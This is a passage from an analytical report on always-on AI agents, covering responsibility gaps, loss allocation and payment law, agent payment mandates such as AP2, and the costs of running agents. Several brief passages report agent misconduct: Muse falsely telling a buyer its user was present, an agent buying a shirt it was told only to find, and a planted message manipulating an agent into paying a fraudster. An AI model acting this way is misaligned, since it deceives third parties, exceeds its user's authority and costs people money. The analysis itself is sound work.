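Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while people use them. The model inside today's agents usually stays the same between updates. The argument still applies, though, because no programmer wrote a rule that produced this message, and the information an agent stores about its user changes from day to day.

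One reply is that people can be responsible without predicting exactly what will happen. If a man lets an untrained dog loose in a playground, he is to blame when it bites a child, even though he could not have known which child or when. In the same way, Meta chose to release an agent that can write to strangers, and Robb chose to let it deal with his buyers. A defender of Matthias could answer that this makes them responsible only for taking a risk. Thousands of other sellers may have taken the same risk without causing harm, and it seems odd to blame Robb more than them. But blaming people more when their risk leads to harm is common in both law and everyday morality. For example, drivers who look at their phones are blamed more if they hit someone.

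The second premise also fits the user better than the provider. Robb had no way of knowing that Muse would tell a buyer he was there. Meta couldn't have predicted that message either, but with millions of agents it could be fairly sure that some would make false statements, and it could measure how often. It could then decide whether that rate was acceptable, so the gap mostly closes for the provider.

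The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggests thinking of people and their machines as collaborators, with the people in charge. In a 2018 article on automated cars and weapons, he argued that responsibility should depend on who supervises the machine and who can stop or update it. By that test, responsibility for Muse again falls mostly on Meta, though Robb could also have stopped it if he had been watching. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

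John Danaher observes in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm want to blame someone who deserves it, and that a robot is not a suitable target. Even if Meta had paid the buyer for his wasted evening, he might still have wanted an apology from whoever lied to him, but no person had lied. Muse apologized, but in Robb's name and for something Robb hadn't done.

### The moral crumple zone

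The opposite danger is that people blame whoever is closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents in which much of the blame fell on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. She called such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

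One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left pilots with little practice for such a situation. Elish argues that blaming pilot error hides how far the system's design contributed to the crash.

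Robb was in a similar position on a much smaller scale. The buyer gave him a negative rating for a promise he hadn't made, and Meta replied publicly that in similar cases Muse had been following its users' instructions. But a user who tells her agent to "say whatever gets it sold" has plenty of control over what follows, so she isn't a crumple zone if she gets the blame. Whether Robb was one depends on what he told Muse.

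Approval requests could create moral crumple zones on a large scale. If clicking "yes" makes a user responsible, a provider can protect itself by asking about everything. Anthropic's coding study suggested that people read less carefully the more often an agent asks, so such a rule would give providers a reason to weaken oversight. An approval should count against the user only if the question was clear and came in time for her to prevent the harm. If Muse first asked Robb about the sale when the buyer was already outside, his answer should carry very little weight.

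### Who should pay?

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) points out that there is no rule yet for who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but misjudges what the user wanted. Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants the rule settled in advance, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. There are four main options, and each gives people different reasons to be careful.

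| Who pays | What this encourages | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User | Narrow permissions and regular checks | The provider has less reason to fix faults that only it can fix |
| Provider | A safer product | Higher prices, constant questions and careless users |
| Both, according to fault | Care on both sides | Long disputes over small sums |
| Insurer | Fast payment and, if premiums vary with risk, safer design | Everyone becomes less careful if premiums don't vary |

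A made-up example shows how Wagman's test works. Suppose an agent has a million users, and every month one in 100 loses $40 because the agent agrees to a meeting without checking whether the user is free. The losses total $400,000 a month. For $100,000 a month, the provider could add a check that prevents three quarters of these losses, saving users $300,000. If users bear the losses, the provider has little reason besides its reputation to pay for the check. Users could instead read every message before it goes out, but if that takes each of them an hour a month, and an hour is worth $20, they would spend $20 million worth of time to save at most $400,000. The provider should therefore bear the losses from this kind of mistake.

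For other mistakes, the user is responsible under this test. Only she knows the lowest price she would take for her bicycle, and she can type it in a few seconds. If the provider had to compensate everyone who later regretted a sale, users would have no reason to set a minimum, and the agent would probably ask about every offer. It seems fair for her to bear the loss when the agent does what she clearly allowed, and for the provider to bear it when the agent ignores a limit or invents a fact.

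The other party to a deal shouldn't have to work out whether the user or the provider was at fault. A landlord, for example, can't see the user's instructions or the provider's software. A rule could let him claim his loss from either of them and leave them to divide it between themselves. He would be more likely to be paid, but the rule could be hard on the user if the provider's terms then made her bear the whole loss. It would therefore need to stop providers from shifting their own share to users.

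Dividing a loss by fault takes evidence, and the provider usually holds most of it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* faced a smaller version of this problem. Air Canada was in the best position to prove the reduced fare but provided no evidence, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. Courts could likewise assume that a user didn't allow an action if the provider can't show from its activity logs that she did. Providers would then have a good reason to keep complete logs and record permissions clearly.

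Wagman also cites the card industry's rule that whichever party had not adopted chip technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could make a provider liable whenever its agent discloses an address without approval, unless the provider runs a check outside the model that blocks such messages. The rule would be easy to apply because nobody would have to prove what the agent intended or whether its designers were careless. But it could also keep today's safeguards as the standard after better ones exist, and a provider might install the required check and do nothing more.

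Clear rules would make insurance easier, since an insurer can set a price only if it knows which losses it must cover. It could charge less for an agent that asks before disclosing an address, and pay a landlord's $50 claim without a lawsuit. But agent failures, unlike most house fires, aren't independent. If a faulty update makes a million agents confirm viewings that nobody wants, a million claims could arrive in the same week. An insurer would probably limit how much it pays for a single fault. The provider is the natural choice to bear the rest, because it decides when an update goes out and can test it on a few thousand users first.

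## Who bears the loss when an agent spends money wrongly?

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the money has usually left the user's account before anyone disputes who was at fault. Whether she gets it back depends largely on payment law, where the main question is whether she authorised the payment.

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a certain pair of headphones for up to $200. It could go wrong in three ways:

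- **(a) Wrong model:** the agent buys different headphones for $189.
- **(b) Over the limit:** it buys the right ones for $260.
- **(c) Fraud:** a planted message tricks it into paying a fraudster $189 for headphones that never arrive.

### Did she authorise the payment?

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic payments from a bank account, including debit card payments. If a payment was unauthorised and the customer reports it in time, the bank must refund all or most of it. A payment is unauthorised if somebody else made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But this excludes payments by anyone she gave her card, password or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, she is liable even if the person she gave access to, such as a relative or colleague, spends more than she allowed.

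If the same reasoning applies to an agent, she bears the loss in cases (a) and (b) once she has given it her login. In (b) she owes the full $260, not the $200 she had agreed to. She could object that the exclusion covers only a "person", and software is not one. But if the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself, and if the provider made it, the provider is a company to which she gave access. She also benefited by receiving a pair of headphones.

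Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, leads to the same result in (a) and (b). It limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to someone she has lent her card to. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised.

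Case (c) is harder. If the planted message makes the agent reveal her card number and the fraudster then uses it, the payment is very probably unauthorised. If the agent sends the money itself, the bank can argue that she gave the agent access. She can answer that the fraudster made the payment, using her agent as his tool, and that she never gave him any authority. US courts don't seem to have settled which view is right.

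With a credit card, she may not need to win that argument. Regulation Z also lets her dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, if she writes to the card company within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. This rule doesn't help her in (a), because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Regulation E has no such rule for debit cards.

After any of these mistakes, she should disconnect the agent and tell the bank. Under Regulation E, payments by someone she once gave access to count as unauthorised only if they are made after the bank receives that notice.

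### Payment rules in the EU and the UK

In Europe, too, who bears the loss depends first on whether the customer consented to the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that somebody used the right password doesn't necessarily prove that the customer agreed.

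Giving an agent one's password has different consequences in the US and Europe. Under Regulation E in the US, carelessness doesn't increase a customer's liability, but she loses protection against people she gave access to. The European rules have no such exclusion, but a customer who is grossly negligent with her password can lose the whole sum. A bank could argue that giving the password to an agent was grossly negligent, especially if the bank's terms forbid sharing it.

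For most online payments, European banks must also check two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to the exact amount and payee. In case (b), the user would see $260 on screen before she agreed. If she instead let a shop charge her later without fixing the amount, she could ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. Her $200 limit would support that claim, though the bank could argue that her agent had accepted the price.

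The UK offers consumers the most protection in case (c). Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 when a fraudster deceives them into making a bank transfer within the UK, unless the consumer was grossly careless. The rule refers to deceiving a consumer, so it may not apply if the fraudster deceived only the consumer's software. For credit cards, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company liable alongside the seller for a breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new refunds for people deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank, but these would not cover a purchase from a fake headphone shop.

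### Returns and card disputes

In the EU and the UK, the simplest remedy for the wrong headphones is to send them back. A consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though she may have to pay the return postage. This works in (b) too. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for fixed dates, so an agent that books holidays can cause a more lasting loss than one that buys headphones. The US has no general right to return online purchases, so buyers there depend on the shop's policy.

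Card networks have their own dispute rules, which also apply to debit cards. Her bank can reclaim a payment from the shop's bank if, for example, the goods never arrived, were not as described or cost more than the agreed price. Cases (a) and (b) don't fit any of these grounds, because the shop described the headphones correctly and charged what the agent had agreed to pay. If the shop had to refund her, it would also be paying for somebody else's faulty software.

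| Remedy | (a) Wrong model | (b) $260 | (c) Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer or debit card (Regulation E) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unsettled if the agent sent the money |
| US credit card (Regulation Z) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Good, because nothing arrived |
| EU and UK payment rules | Unlikely | Possible if she never approved the amount | Depends on the country and payment method |
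| Return to the shop | 14 days in the EU and UK; shop's policy in the US | Same as (a) | Useless |
| Card-network dispute | Unlikely | Unlikely | Good |

### How a mandate works

Much of this uncertainty arises because the bank can't see what the user told her agent. A *mandate* is a signed digital record of what she authorised the agent to buy. Google announced the best-documented system for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The first version supported purchases made while the user is present, and version 0.2 also describes purchases made while she is away. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now developing AP2 further.

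AP2 uses two mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. With the user present, AP2's *Flow Examples* would have the headphone purchase go like this:

1. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs the order, with its items and price, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
2. The agent drafts a *checkout mandate*, which covers that order, and a *payment mandate*, which covers the amount, the payee and the card.
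3. A screen that no language model controls shows the user both mandates. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that looks after her card details. That company checks it and issues a token, a substitute for the card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its order, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same order.
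6. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

The checks in steps 4 and 5 must use ordinary software, but the signature in step 3 may not be the user's own, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its key after the user has approved. If the user later claims that the provider's agent misled her, the provider's signature is weaker evidence against her than one that only she could have made.

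### What changes when the user is away

A proactive agent may find the headphones at three in the morning. For such purchases, the user signs *open* mandates in advance. These mandates set conditions instead of approving a particular order, and they name the agent's digital key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with that key. The card company and the shop then check the closed mandates against the conditions in the open ones.

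These conditions can include a list of acceptable products, approved shops, a price range and a date. For repeat purchases, she can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments. A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has a $200 limit, one approved shop and a $199 pair of trainers. The open mandates expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, but an agent waiting for a price to fall might need weeks, and by then the user may have changed her mind.

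The shop normally receives the checkout mandate but not the payment conditions, so it doesn't have to learn that she would pay up to $200. A shop that processes its own payments might still find out. If the shop can't tell whether an order meets her conditions, it can require her to come back and approve the purchase herself.

Mandates work best in case (b). The software compares $260 with the $200 limit and rejects the payment, so there is nothing to refund. In case (a), a condition that names the exact model would block the wrong one, but "wireless headphones under $200" would allow hundreds of models. In case (c), a list of approved shops should keep out the fraudster, unless he had already manipulated the agent when it drafted the list and the user didn't notice the added shop.

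### Visa, Mastercard and ChatGPT Wallet

Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes for agents in April 2025. With Visa Intelligent Commerce, the agent pays with a token, within spending limits set by the user. Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol that October so that shops could recognise approved agents by their digital signatures. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives tokens to agents that have registered with the company. Mastercard worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user allowed, and introduced it in March 2026.

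OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, after shelving an earlier checkout feature. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The approval also creates a record of what she authorised the agent to buy, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). So far, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible US card can use the wallet.

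| Scheme | What the user approves | What the agent pays with |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | One order, or conditions for a later order | A token issued after a check of the payment mandate |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Limits on the agent's spending | A Visa token |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's use of her card, within her instructions | A token for a registered agent |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase | A token from the card's network |

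In the headphones example, Wallet would show the user the $260 charge and ask her to approve it. She can then stop the purchase, but if she taps yes without reading, she has plainly authorised the payment. This will probably happen fairly often, since testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands, though people may take more care with their own money.

The approval step is also unlikely to remain for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman argues that an agent which needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". One tap seems a small effort to avoid the first two cases when buying headphones, but it would be more of a nuisance for someone whose agent buys groceries twice a week.

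All these schemes depend on shops accepting them. Pogorelec notes that fraud filters may reject genuine agent purchases, because shops have spent years tuning them to stop automated buyers. Competing formats would make acceptance harder. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes an effort to make three of these formats work together.

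### What a mandate proves

With valid mandates and receipts, an investigator can see which terms somebody signed, which agent could use them and what the shop sold, and whether anyone has altered the records. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes these records as evidence of what the user and each company saw. If the $260 payment went through despite a signed limit of $200, the records would show that a company had failed to make a required check. That company would be an obvious candidate to bear the loss, but AP2 does not cover how disputes are resolved, so nothing in the protocol obliges the company to pay.

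In case (a), a mandate may even weaken the user's position. Suppose she asks for "the headphones my brother has", and the agent searches her messages and picks a model whose name differs by one digit. The agent drafts a mandate, and she approves it with the wrong model shown on the screen. The record now proves that she agreed to buy headphones she never wanted. Her original request would show the mistake, but the shop and the bank don't have it.

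Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) illustrates this gap with a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has an order from her account, the provider has her instruction and the payment service has a charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The article proposes that the provider keep the original request and turn it into limits that the user approves before the agent starts and the other companies can check. This would help with the shirt, because "no purchase" is easy to check, but less with the brother's headphones, because she might also overlook the wrong digit when approving the limits.

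In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would generally require agents with a user's authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to find or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated a task. According to Fortune, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' records.

Signatures don't protect the user from false information either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested an earlier version of AP2 with prompt injection, explains that the protocol verifies signatures but can't guarantee that the information behind the mandates was trustworthy. In case (c), the fraudster's shop could sign a valid order for headphones it doesn't have.

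Wagman's main criticism is that permission to spend money doesn't include permission to make judgments. She imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The agent stays within budget and every business delivers what it ordered, but the holiday is nothing like what the family asked for. Wagman wants mandates to record priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

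That condition would prevent a lot of harm, and software could check it if shops labelled refundable fares consistently. A preference for a hotel "near the beach" is harder to turn into a rule. Even if the family had written "within ten minutes' walk", they might have accepted twelve minutes for a much better hotel. Mandates can therefore prevent more bad choices than they do now, but part of the agent's job is to make choices that nobody has specified.

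### Should the bank, the provider or the user pay?

Payment firms say better records will make disputes easier to settle. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for agent payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see information about what the consumer had authorised. According to AP2's documentation, its records should also help card networks establish rules on liability. OpenAI leaves returns to the shop and preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one about a defective item.

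These steps are sensible, but none of them would get the user a refund in case (a). Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and payment but badly for liability, because each company negotiating them would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

Bankers discussed the problem in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An agent could also get access to more of a bank account than a purchase requires. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

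That rule would make the provider pay in case (b), where its agent ignored a clear limit, and usually in (a). But the user would have to claim the money from a provider whose terms may limit its liability, whereas her bank can just credit her account. The bank could refund her first and then recover the money from the provider. UK banks already do something similar for scams, where the sender's bank reimburses the victim and the recipient's bank pays half.

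Banks can fairly object to paying for every loss. In case (a), a bank sees an ordinary payment to an ordinary shop and has no reason to stop it. In case (c), it has more information, because it may know that the payee's account is new or has received complaints. But its systems may not be ready to handle payments made by agents. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports two industry leaders' warning that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

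Some banks have responded by changing their terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post on customer experience, names Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks that now hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

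Such terms may change less than they seem to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it, and it makes the bank prove that a disputed payment was authorised. In cases (a) and (b), the customer would probably bear the loss even without the new terms. In case (c), where the law is unclear, the terms could discourage people from making claims they might win.

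### Guarantees and insurance

A few companies offer more than the law requires. Link's free returns would solve case (a) for a Muse user who notices the mistake in time. Kiplinger writes that American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, but doesn't give the limits or conditions. A user should find out which agents the protection covers, and whether "incorrect" includes a purchase that met her written instructions but wasn't what she meant. Visa's and Mastercard's "zero liability" promises apply to unauthorised payments, so they probably wouldn't help in (a) or (b).

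Insurers sell cover for AI errors, but mainly to businesses. Munich Re has insured companies against underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. The policy pays when a system performs worse than expected, so a business whose agent makes the expected number of mistakes would have to bear the loss itself.

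A provider could probably afford to guarantee small purchases. Suppose that one purchase in 200 is wrong, the average price is $100 and shops take back three quarters of the wrong items. With these invented figures, refunding the rest would cost 12.5 cents per purchase. The bigger problem is that users might claim a refund whenever they regretted buying something. Mandates could help, because the provider could promise to refund any purchase that broke a signed condition. That would cover the $260 headphones, and the wrong model if the user had named the right one.

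Until such guarantees are common, the user can limit the damage herself. Kiplinger recommends a separate account with a small balance for the agent. A card with a $200 limit would also prevent the $260 purchase, whatever the agent had agreed to. In the US, she is more likely to recover money lost to fraud if she uses a credit card instead of a debit card. None of this would stop the agent from buying the wrong headphones for $189, so she should also tell it to buy only from shops that accept returns.

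## What does an always-on agent cost, and who pays?

An always-on agent costs a little money every time it looks at a page, including the many times it finds nothing. The provider initially pays to check for changes, reason about them, act on them, and keep a computer in a data centre ready for each user. It then has to recover the money from its users, the businesses they buy from, or its other products.

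### The price of watching one page

Language models read and write text in tokens, which here means pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Take a page of flat listings that is 5,000 tokens long. If the model reads it every 15 minutes, that makes 2,880 readings in 30 days:

2,880 × 5,000 = 14.4 million tokens

Ordinary software could instead compare the versions and call the model only when something has changed. If that happens 30 times in the month, the model reads far less:

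30 × 5,000 = 150,000 tokens

In October 2026, OpenAI charged developers $2.00 for every million tokens that its model GPT-5.6 Terra read and $12.00 for every million it wrote, according to Dodo Payments' *OpenAI Billing Explained*. At those prices, the first method costs $28.80 a month and the second 30 cents. Watching 20 such pages would cost $576 a month with the first method and $6 with the second, so no provider could offer the first for $20 a month.

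Meta charges developers $1.25 per million tokens read by Muse Spark 1.3, which would cut the cost of the month's reading from $28.80 to $18. If developers let Meta train future models on their data, the price falls to 10 cents per million tokens, and the month's reading would cost $1.44.

These are list prices for outside developers. A provider that runs its own model presumably pays less, and it may use a different model. Dots launched with GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The ratio between the two methods stays the same whatever the price.

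### Ways to save, and what they lose

The table uses the GPT-5.6 Terra price and leaves out the cost of the few words the model writes after each check. The small model is hypothetical. It costs a tenth as much as Terra, reads every version of the page and passes 100 of them to the larger model.

| Method | Cost in 30 days | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the page every 15 minutes | $28.80 | Little |
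| Model reads it every hour | $7.20 | Two in three flats that are listed for only 20 minutes |
| Model reads it every four hours | $1.80 | Eleven in twelve of those flats |
| Small model filters first | $3.88 | Any flat the small model overlooks |
| Plain comparison filters first | $0.30 | Changes in parts of the page that the software ignores |
| The site sends 30 event notices | $0.30 | Anything the site sends no notice about |

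Plain comparison costs as little as 30 cents only when the page rarely changes. If the page had a rotating advertisement, the software would call the model almost as often as before. A small model can filter out the advertisement, but the larger model never receives what the small one rejects, so using a stronger large model can't make up for a poor filter.

Event notices, where they exist, are just as cheap and faster. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks respond only to Gmail, Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A user looking for a flat can work around this limit if the listing site offers email alerts, because each alert that reaches her Gmail account can start the task.

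At each check, the model may need to read its instructions and what it remembers about the user as well as the page. If these add 20,000 tokens, the monthly cost of checking every 15 minutes rises from $28.80 to $144. Providers can also reduce the cost by storing text that the model has recently processed and charging less to reuse it. OpenAI charges 20 cents per million tokens for reused text, a tenth of its normal price, which would reduce the $144 to about $40.

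The model still gets the same text, so its answers needn't be worse. But the discount usually applies only if the text is identical from the beginning and the provider hasn't yet cleared it from storage. A provider therefore has a reason to update an agent's memory less often, which makes the agent more likely to work from outdated information.

The Register reported in February 2026 that Benjamin De Kraker, an AI specialist and early OpenClaw user, spent almost $20 in one night on a reminder to buy milk. His agent ran every half hour to check whether it was time, and each time it sent about 120,000 tokens to one of Anthropic's most expensive models, which cost around 75 cents. At that rate, the reminder would have cost $1,080 for a full month, while a simple timer would have done the same job for almost nothing.

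### Reasoning, acting and the cloud computer

Once checking is cheap, most of the money goes on the rest of the work. Suppose ten of the 30 changes need careful reasoning. For each one, the model reads 30,000 tokens of mail, calendar entries and memory, and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Reading and writing each cost 6 cents, because a written token costs six times as much as a read one. The reasoning therefore costs $1.20 for the month.

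Acting in a browser can cost more, because the model usually has to reread its earlier steps before taking the next one. If a booking takes 30 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step and 150,000 at the last, for a total of 2.3 million tokens and about $4.65. If the earlier text is stored, only the new part of each step is charged at full price, and the booking costs about 74 cents. The agent could also replace older steps with a summary, but the summary might leave out an instruction, as happened with Yue's inbox.

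A well-designed flat hunt with three bookings would use less than $4 worth of tokens a month. Safety checks cost extra, because a second model has to read what the agent proposes. OpenAI doesn't charge for automatic review when people use Codex through a ChatGPT account, and the checks don't count towards their limits. This is sensible, because users who had to pay for each check would have a reason to turn them off.

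The last cost is the computer itself. Meta gives every Muse user a cloud server with 8 GB of memory, and ChatGPT Work comes with one of the same size, according to *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026). If each server cost Meta $5 a month (an invented figure), 10 million of them would cost $50 million a month. About a quarter of Muse users use their agent on a given day, so Meta could save much of this by pausing idle servers and keeping just their files, though agents would then take a little longer to start work.

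### Current prices and limits

Dots have become much cheaper to try. Personal accounts used to need ChatGPT Pro to run them, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The $20 Plus plan now includes them too (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Forlini (2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*) calls the agents "compute-heavy" and reports that OpenAI said better efficiency allowed it to include them in Plus.

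Muse has a free tier and two paid ones, which the technology site tbreak lists as Power and Maximum. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest users.

The Pro prices in the table come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The table also includes Notis, a smaller service, because it charges differently.

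| Agent | Price per month | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free, $20 or $100 | More use on the paid tiers |
| Dots, personal plans | $20 for Plus; $100, $200 or $500 for Pro | More use on the more expensive plans |
| Dots, ChatGPT Business | $20 to $25 for a standard seat, $100 to $125 for a premium one | Standard seats have a limit for every five hours, premium ones don't |
| Duet | Part of Claude Pro and Max | Checks count against the Claude allowance |
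| Notis | Depends on the plan | A budget in dollars, from which each message is deducted |

A user can't tell from these prices how closely an agent will watch a page. OpenAI gives clearer limits for ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks, although dots may work differently. A free user can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day, or up to 90 runs in a 30-day month. A Plus user can have five, each running up to once an hour, or up to 3,600 runs. A Pro user can have 15 active tasks. Event-triggered tasks, which need a paid plan, can run up to 30 times an hour in total.

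Even on the most expensive plan, a scheduled task can't check a page every 15 minutes. The limits also mean people who pay nothing hear about a good flat up to a day later than those who pay $20, which could matter a lot in a city where many people are looking for one.

### Three ways to pay

With a subscription, the user pays the same amount however much her agent works. She can't get a surprise bill, and light users help to pay for heavy ones. But every extra check costs the provider money and earns it nothing, so the provider will be inclined to check less often than she would like. Duet saves money this way by waiting several hours between checks.

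Usage charges reverse this. The user pays for what the agent does and can have it check as often as she likes, but she also pays for its mistakes and pointless work, as De Kraker did. Notis adds 20% to OpenAI's published prices and lets users see the tokens each request uses. Its income rises when its agent does more, so it has less reason than a subscription service to cut unnecessary work.

Many products combine the two. On personal ChatGPT plans, people who reach their limit can buy credits to keep using features such as Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. OpenAI warns that the usage total for a Work or Codex chat may leave out some background activity that still consumes credits. The total could therefore understate what an agent costs if it works mostly in the background.

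Spending limits help control costs, but they can also stop an agent from working. Dodo Payments explains that developers who pay OpenAI by the token can set either an alert, which lets the work continue, or a hard limit, which stops all requests until the limit is raised or the next month begins. If an agent reaches a hard limit on the 20th, it stops watching for flats, and the user may not notice.

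The third way is to take a share of what the agent buys or sells. Mark Zuckerberg said at Meta's developer conference in September that Muse would be free "for a huge number of tokens" and that Meta expected to profit from a small fee on transactions. In October he added that businesses would pay the fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is more than $200.

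Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in even more per person. If Meta charged a 2% fee on purchases (an invented figure), a user would have to spend $15,000 a year through Muse, or make 75 purchases of $200 each, for Meta to earn $300. At 5%, the user would have to spend $6,000. Many households spend that much in a year, but Muse would have to handle a large part of their shopping.

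For now, Muse is expensive to run. Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other investments in the third quarter, and its total cash outflow exceeded its inflow, though these figures cover far more than Muse. Zuckerberg plans to make Muse use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year and expects high profits within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S links these costs to Zuckerberg's wish to earn money from the agent sooner.

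A fee on businesses can raise prices for shoppers too. If a shop pays Meta 2% on a tenth of its sales and spreads the cost over all its customers, prices rise by 0.2%, including for people who have no agent. The fee also gives Meta a financial interest in what Muse buys and where.

### Costs outside the bill

Plain comparison saves the provider money but doesn't reduce the website's costs. The software still loads the page 2,880 times a month, as often as 48 people who each look twice a day. If the page has 2 MB of text and pictures, the site sends 5.76 GB a month to one agent. With 10,000 such agents and an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, the site's owner pays $2,880 a month to serve visitors that don't look at its advertisements, so some owners would rather refuse agents altogether.

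Most of this traffic is avoidable. Web software can check whether a page has changed since the last visit, and a site that supports this sends only a short reply if it hasn't. A provider could also check a public page once on behalf of all its users each time, which would cut 28.8 million visits to 2,880. That doesn't work for pages whose content depends on who is signed in.

Meta wants customers' agents to communicate directly with businesses' agents instead of using websites as people do. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said the company was working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for this, called the Personal Agent Protocol. A short answer from a shop's agent could replace dozens of page loads, saving both sides money. Li expects uneven adoption because some businesses fear losing their direct relationship with customers.

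The user also has to spend time setting up the agent, reading its questions, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. The price of the plan doesn't include this time, which can easily be worth more than the money she spends if the agent is cheap or free.

### When does an agent pay for itself?

For one month, let *T* be the hours the agent saves, *S* the hours the user spends supervising it, and *w* the value of an hour of her time. *P* is the price, and *E* is the expected loss from errors, including the time she takes to correct them. The agent is worth having if

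*w*(*T* − *S*) > *P* + *E*

and it breaks even when

*T* = *S* + (*P* + *E*)/*w*.

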